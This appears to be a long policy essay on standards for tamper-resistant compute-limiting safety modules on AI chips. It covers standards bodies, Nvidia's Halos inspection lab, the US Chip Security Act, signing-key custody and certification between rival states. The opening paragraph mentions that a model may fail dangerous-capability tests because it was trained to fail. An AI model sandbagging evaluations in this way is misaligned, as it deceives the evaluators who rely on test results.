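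Dangerous capabilities are easier to test for, but the tests mainly show that a capability is present, not that it is absent. A model that gives working instructions for a weapon has the capability. If a model doesn't give them, the testers may have asked in the wrong way, or the developer may have trained it to fail. Someone could also add the capability later through further training or by connecting the model to other software. An attested score can show that a particular model failed a particular test under stated conditions, and a standard should limit the certificate to that claim.

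## Who would write the standard, run the tests and authorise changes?

A standard for safety modules involves three jobs: writing the requirements, testing devices against them, and approving later changes to the firmware or the limit. If one organisation did all three, it could loosen any requirement that its favoured devices failed. Different organisations therefore have to do them, and rival governments will care a great deal about who gets which job.

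### Possible authors

| Author | Usual speed | Who decides | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC | About three years | National standards bodies, with one vote each | Voluntary unless a law or contract requires it |
| ITU | About two months to approve a finished technical draft, longer if it affects regulation | Mainly its 194 member states | Voluntary unless a state adopts it |
| IEEE | Up to four years for a normal project | Individual engineers or companies | Voluntary unless a law or contract requires it |
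| Industry consortium | One to two years | Member companies | Contracts and market pressure |
| National agency | Months to several years | The agency, usually after public comment | Can bind government buyers, and exporters if a law allows it |
| Treaty body | Often a decade or more to create | Member states | Binding on states that join |

The United States and China both vote in ISO/IEC, so it has the membership that a limit between rivals would need. Votes there can block a proposal. In 2018, members refused to add Simon and Speck, two ciphers designed by the US National Security Agency, to a general encryption standard, partly because some delegates distrusted the agency. Later that year, however, both ciphers appeared in ISO/IEC standards for radio tags, which a different committee handled.

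After a standard is published, it can take years to accredit anyone to test against it. ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how companies manage AI risks, was published in December 2023. According to CEPA, a Washington think tank, Britain's accreditation service accredited the first certifier under its scheme in January 2026. Auditors for that standard mostly examine a company's procedures. A laboratory that tests modules would also need lasers, X-ray machines and people who know how to attack chips, so it could take longer to set up.

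Atlas Computing presented flexHEG to the ITU as a research concept at a standards event in 2025. Several parties would update its rules through what the ITU report calls a "multilateral, cryptographically secure input channel", and the rules could cover the sharing of AI's benefits as well as safety. No ITU draft on such hardware seems to have followed. A draft would probably have to go through the ITU's slower approval procedure, which applies to subjects that affect regulation and in which one member state's opposition can block approval.

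A consortium could move faster because its members build the chips. The Trusted Computing Group, an industry consortium, wrote the specification for the TPM, a small security chip found in most business computers. It published version 2.0 in 2014, and ISO/IEC adopted it in 2015, with China, Russia and the United States voting in favour. Agreement was easier because the TPM can use different countries' encryption methods. But the TPM largely protects a computer for its owner, and chip makers would be less eager to specify a device that restricts their customers.

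National and regional authorities can give a standard legal force. CEPA notes that a company following a European standard for the AI Act will be presumed to comply with the relevant parts of the law once the European Commission recognises that standard. NIST's AI risk framework is voluntary and has no official certification.

A treaty body would have the strongest claim to bind states, but it would take the longest to set up. Governments negotiated the Chemical Weapons Convention from 1980 to 1992, and it took effect in 1997. The most practical sequence is for a consortium to draft the technical specification in public, with independent attackers and several governments involved, and then submit it to ISO/IEC. Negotiators of a later treaty could refer to the finished text and spend their time on the size of the limit.

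### Nvidia's own inspection laboratory

In June 2026, the ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB) accredited Nvidia's Halos AI Systems Inspection Lab under ISO/IEC 17020, the standard for inspection bodies. ANAB (2026) describes this as its first accredited inspection programme for *physical AI*, which means robots, vehicles and other machines that AI controls.

The laboratory inspects products that other companies build around Halos, Nvidia's package of safety hardware and software. According to NVIDIA's *Ecosystem Safety for Physical AI*, inspectors check designs and documents against Nvidia's safety manuals and outside standards for functional safety and cybersecurity. They share their checklist with the customer at the start, list unresolved points after each audit, and issue a report and a certificate at the end. An outside agency still has to certify the complete robot or vehicle.

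This is inspection rather than testing, so a laboratory would normally need accreditation under another standard, ISO/IEC 17025, to run the voltage-glitch or tampering tests.

The 2012 edition of ISO/IEC 17020 sets out three degrees of independence for inspection bodies. A Type A body has no part in designing, making, selling or using the things it inspects. A Type B body is a separate unit that inspects only for its parent organisation. A Type C body can belong to a company that makes or supplies such products and can inspect for outside customers, as long as nobody inspects an item they helped to design or make. Neither ANAB's announcement nor Nvidia's programme page gives a type for Halos. Type C seems to fit best, because the laboratory serves other companies and Nvidia supplies part of each system it inspects.

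There is a good case for the arrangement. Nvidia's engineers know better than any outsider how Halos fails, and they can find a mistake before a partner pays for full certification. Accreditation subjects the laboratory to outside checks on its competence and impartiality, which an ordinary in-house review would lack. Nvidia also has a commercial reason to be strict, because a robot that injured someone would damage Halos's reputation.

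The main objection is that Nvidia writes some of the requirements, sells the platform and benefits when more partners pass. ANAB assesses how the laboratory works, not each product it approves. Boeing's 737 MAX shows the risk of such a conflict of interest. The US aviation regulator had authorised Boeing employees to do much of the certification work on its behalf. After two crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, a House committee found several cases in which those employees had failed to pass important safety information to the regulator.

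The objection is much stronger for a compute limit, because nobody is hurt on the day a meter undercounts and the customer may welcome the error. A standard for safety modules should therefore require Type A inspectors and equally independent test laboratories, and require the manufacturer to provide designs, samples and technical help.

Even an independent laboratory may be lenient with a manufacturer that chooses and pays it. In a two-year trial published in 2013, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a remedy with industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Normally each plant hired its own pollution auditor. In the trial group, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants reduced their emissions. A module regulator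 could copy this by collecting a fee from manufacturers and choosing the laboratory itself, although random assignment would be less effective because few laboratories could do the work.

### The Chip Security Act

In the United States, the Commerce Department may soon have to set the first official requirements for chip security. The *Chip Security Act*, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would direct the department to "issue standards" for security mechanisms on advanced chips. A committee approved a revised version 42 to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*.

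The March version accepts mechanisms in software, firmware, hardware or physical security. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) gives on-site audits, legal attestations and location trackers as examples. A legal attestation is a company's formal statement about where its chips are and, unlike the signed attestation that a chip produces, involves no cryptography. The department would choose which mechanisms to require, and Rehman points out that a single one, even an audit, could be enough.

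Congress has also relaxed the deadlines. The table compares the two versions, drawing on Rehman's account.

| Step | May 2025 version | March 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Exported chips need a first mechanism | 180 days after enactment | One year after enactment |
| Exporters must report failed checks and tampering | Rule due in 180 days | Rule due in one year |
| Department assesses stronger mechanisms | One year after enactment | Two years after enactment |
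| Department requires stronger mechanisms | Compulsory for those it judges appropriate | Optional, within two years of the assessment |

If the March deadlines became law in December 2026, the first mechanisms would be due by December 2027, and stronger ones might not be compulsory until December 2030. The department could act sooner. But the first mechanism would have to use techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day the act becomes law. That favours audits and reply-time checks over a guarantee processor, which nobody has finished building, and new designs would have to wait for the assessment.

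The act doesn't provide much money for technical work either. The Congressional Budget Office expects the department to need ten more staff, at a total cost of $12 million up to 2031, to write regulations, process licences, find unlicensed exporters and prepare reports. The office's list of tasks doesn't include testing devices, and the full test programme for a single module design would cost about $7 million.

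In June 2026, the bill's sponsor, Representative Bill Huizenga, proposed adding chip security provisions to the annual defence bill. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) would have the department start the assessment on the day of enactment, in "robust consultation with the public". That consultation would be the most obvious opportunity to propose a module standard.

The final text of the defence bill appeared on 8 December. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reports that it runs to more than 4,000 pages and includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips. The article also cites Chris McGuire, a former White House official, who said the bill would make the department require licences for remote access to AI chips. That would address a gap in location checks, which can't show who has rented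 a chip. *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (The Business Times, 2026) confirmed on 9 December that the Chip Security Act was in the House's final version and that Congress was on course to pass it within days.

### Industry's public and private positions

In July 2025, the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), TechNet and other groups called for a "comprehensive technical feasibility and standardization review process" before any legislation, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. In March 2026, the SIA opposed the revised bill and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

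Nvidia belongs to the SIA, but its representatives gave a different answer in private, according to Representative Bill Foster, a physicist who used to design chips and co-sponsored the bill. Foster told MIT Technology Review that they had reacted to the technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America, which relayed the interview, noted that they never put this in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

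Both accounts come from people with a stake in the bill, and both could be true. An engineer who says a chip can answer a timed request is claiming much less than an industry group that has to promise reliable results from every member's chips, in every country, even when smugglers try to evade the check. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool supports Foster on basic feasibility, but not on resistance to smugglers.

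Estimates of time and cost also suggest that a modest scheme is practical. Transformer reports one view that major changes to a chip's architecture take two to three years, and an IAPS estimate that activating existing features could take as little as six months. The scheme might need 100 to 500 landmark servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. A demonstration on H100s used rented cloud servers, which could cost less.

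Nvidia has changed its public position on whether its chips are being smuggled. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". On 3 December 2026, he told senators, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He added in a written statement that no company could stop smuggling alone and that industry and government would have to work together (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*).

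Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist, raised two objections in Tech Policy Press that have held up better than the one about feasibility. He warned that records of chip locations would attract attackers and that honest companies would carry most of the cost. A standard could reduce the first risk by limiting how precisely a chip reports its location and how long anyone keeps the record. The second is harder to avoid, because even companies that never intended to smuggle chips have to prove that they haven't.

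Foster wants to go further than tracking. In 2025, Reuters reported Foster's plan for rules that would stop chips from starting up without the right export licence. In November 2026, Foster said a bill requiring licences to operate advanced GPUs would follow in the new year. That bill would come much closer to a legal mandate for safety modules than the Chip Security Act does, and Congress would have to decide who signs the licences.

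### Who holds the keys

On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a chip designed for China under US export rules. The regulator pointed to proposals in the US Congress for tracking advanced chips. Nvidia denied that its products had backdoors and argued that there was "no such thing as a 'good' secret backdoor" (Taipei Times, 2025).

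Nvidia also rejected *kill switches*, controls that would let someone disable a chip remotely without its owner's consent. It argued that a built-in kill switch would be a permanent flaw that hackers would look for, and that foreign customers would stop trusting American technology. Its example was the Clipper chip, which the US government promoted from 1993 for encrypting telephone calls. Two government agencies would each hold half of every chip's key, so that police with legal authority could listen in. In 1994 the researcher Matt Blaze showed that a user could block this access by forging a 16-bit check value, which took about 65,000 attempts on average. Few people bought phones with the chip, and the scheme soon collapsed.

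The objection to kill switches applies to operating licences, because anyone who stole the signing key could license every chip, and an authority that refused to sign could stop them all. Nvidia already guards keys that would let anyone holding them sign malicious firmware. But an owner can refuse to install a firmware update, whereas an expired licence stops the chip without the owner's consent. The objection to secret backdoors doesn't apply to a published licensing rule, and a timed location check needs no kill switch, as Transformer notes.

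Dividing the authority among several governments reduces the danger from any one of them. Suppose the United States and China each hold two signing keys and a neutral body holds one. If a change needs three signatures, either government can make it with the neutral body's help, over the other's objection. If it needs four, both governments have to agree, but either can then block a security repair the other urgently needs.

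The number of signatures should therefore depend on the change. Raising the limit could need four, while a repair that does not change the limit could need three. The test laboratory would have to confirm that the repair does not change the limit. With reproducible builds, each party could check that it is signing the version the laboratory examined.

Licences create a harder conflict. If a state can sign licences for its own chips, its rival can't shut them down, but the hardware can't stop the state from signing as many as it likes, and the modules would only record what it did. If the rival also has to sign, the hardware can enforce a limit, but the rival can switch off the state's data centres by not signing.

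Issuing licences in advance makes the conflict less severe, because a state with a six-month reserve would have time to negotiate before its chips stopped. But in six months, 100,000 accelerators averaging 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would perform about 6 × 10²⁶ operations, some 60 times the European Union's threshold. A long reserve is safe only if something else, such as a cap on cluster size, prevents the owner from using it for one large training run.

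The internet's address system is a precedent for shared control of a key. Since 2010, the non-profit ICANN has used the system's most important signing key only in recorded ceremonies, with trusted representatives from different countries present. At least three of the seven assigned to a site must attend. Each ceremony normally covers about three months of routine signatures, so ICANN had time to spare when a faulty safe delayed one by several days in February 2020. However, both of ICANN's sites are in the United States, and nearly everyone wants the ceremonies to succeed. Rival states sharing a key would want sites on each other's territory or in neutral countries, and some might gain from a failed ceremony.

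Beijing has continued to object to the American plans. In July 2026 it denounced the move to add the Chip Security Act and two other chip measures to the defence bill, calling them a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). If the Commerce Department wrote the standard alone, Beijing would probably object to that too, even if every technical requirement were sound.

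### Certificates between rivals

Ideally, a laboratory in one country could test a module and every other country would accept the result. NVIDIA points out that 80 countries, including China, recognise ANAB's accreditation, and says an international treaty helps countries recognise each other's certificates. The agreement it calls a treaty is an arrangement among accreditation bodies. It gives a foreign regulator reason to think an inspector is competent, but doesn't oblige that regulator to trust the inspected device with national security.

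Even friendly governments limit their trust in each other's security testing. About 30 countries, not including China or Russia, recognise each other's Common Criteria certificates, but generally only up to EAL2, or EAL4 for products evaluated against certain jointly written profiles. This recognition doesn't cover the highest grades of attack resistance, which a safety module would need.

Rivals also have reason to doubt each other's laboratories, because a laboratory that finds a serious flaw in a module could tell its own intelligence service, leave the flaw out of its report and pass the module. The US government has a formal process for deciding whether to disclose the flaws it finds or keep them for its own use. Since 2021, China has required makers of network products to report flaws to the government within two days of discovering them. Neither government could easily persuade the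 other that its laboratories were exempt from such arrangements.

A dispute over wireless networks shows how a national standard can divide a market. In 2003, China announced that wireless equipment sold there would have to use WAPI, a Chinese security standard whose encryption details it shared only with selected Chinese companies. The United States objected, China suspended the requirement in 2004, and ISO/IEC members rejected WAPI in 2006.

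For safety modules, it would be better to have each side's laboratory test samples from the same batch and to require a pass from both for certification. This would roughly double the testing cost, to about $14 million, which a large manufacturer could easily afford. Either side could still fail a good device for political reasons, so a laboratory that rejected one should have to demonstrate the flaw to the other side within a fixed time. Intelligence agencies would resist this requirement because a demonstration would reveal something about the laboratory's methods of attack.

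### Write it now or wait for working devices?

The main reason to start writing the standard now is that new hardware takes years to displace older chips. A designer who doesn't know the required meter accuracy or halting time can't plan the circuits, and a manufacturer has little reason to pay for a module that no customer or law has specified. Waiting for a working device before writing the standard could therefore mean that nobody builds one.

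The move to post-quantum cryptography is the best evidence for this view. NIST asked for proposals in 2016, when no quantum computer could threaten ordinary encryption, and published its first standards in 2024. The early start looks wise, because the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026 affect some of the cryptography now in use but not those newer standards. NIST also gave researchers years to attack the candidates in public before it chose. In 2022, two of them broke SIKE, a leading candidate, in about an hour on a single processor core, before anyone had to rely on it.

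That precedent is less helpful than it appears, because safety modules are an unfinished defence. In 2016 the attackers' machine did not exist yet, but researchers could already build and test defences against it on ordinary computers.

Opponents of an early standard can point to WEP, the original security method for Wi-Fi, which the IEEE published in 1997. In 2001, researchers described a practical way to recover its keys. By then, manufacturers had built WEP into much equipment, and the interim replacement had to run on that old hardware. The full replacement arrived in 2004, but many shops kept using WEP. Thieves who took data on at least 45 million payment cards from the US retailer TJX reportedly got in through one such network. A weak requirement in a module standard could last just as long, and it would be harder to fix because the module's circuits are permanent.

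An early standard could also protect the companies that dominate the market. Nvidia would have the most engineers to send to committee meetings and the most to gain from a standard based on its existing counters and keys. CEPA notes that large companies can absorb the cost of overlapping AI standards, while small vendors may struggle. Conformance testing would have the same effect, because a fixed testing bill costs a small manufacturer far more per chip. A regulator could divide the cost across the industry according to sales, but large manufacturers would then help pay for their competitors' tests.

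Waiting seems riskier than starting now, provided that the first standard is easy to change. A committee could begin with the definition of an operation, the test methods and the list of threats, because these don't depend on a finished device. The numerical limits should remain provisional until independent teams have attacked real prototypes in public, with prizes for success. ISO and IEC publish *technical specifications* for subjects that are still developing. They normally review each one after three years, and after six they either turn it into a full standard or withdraw it.

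A specification that took three years from January 2027 would appear in early 2030, and some manufacturers could already be selling modules by then. A consortium could publish the definitions and test methods within about a year, early enough for the Commerce Department to use them when it assesses stronger mechanisms.
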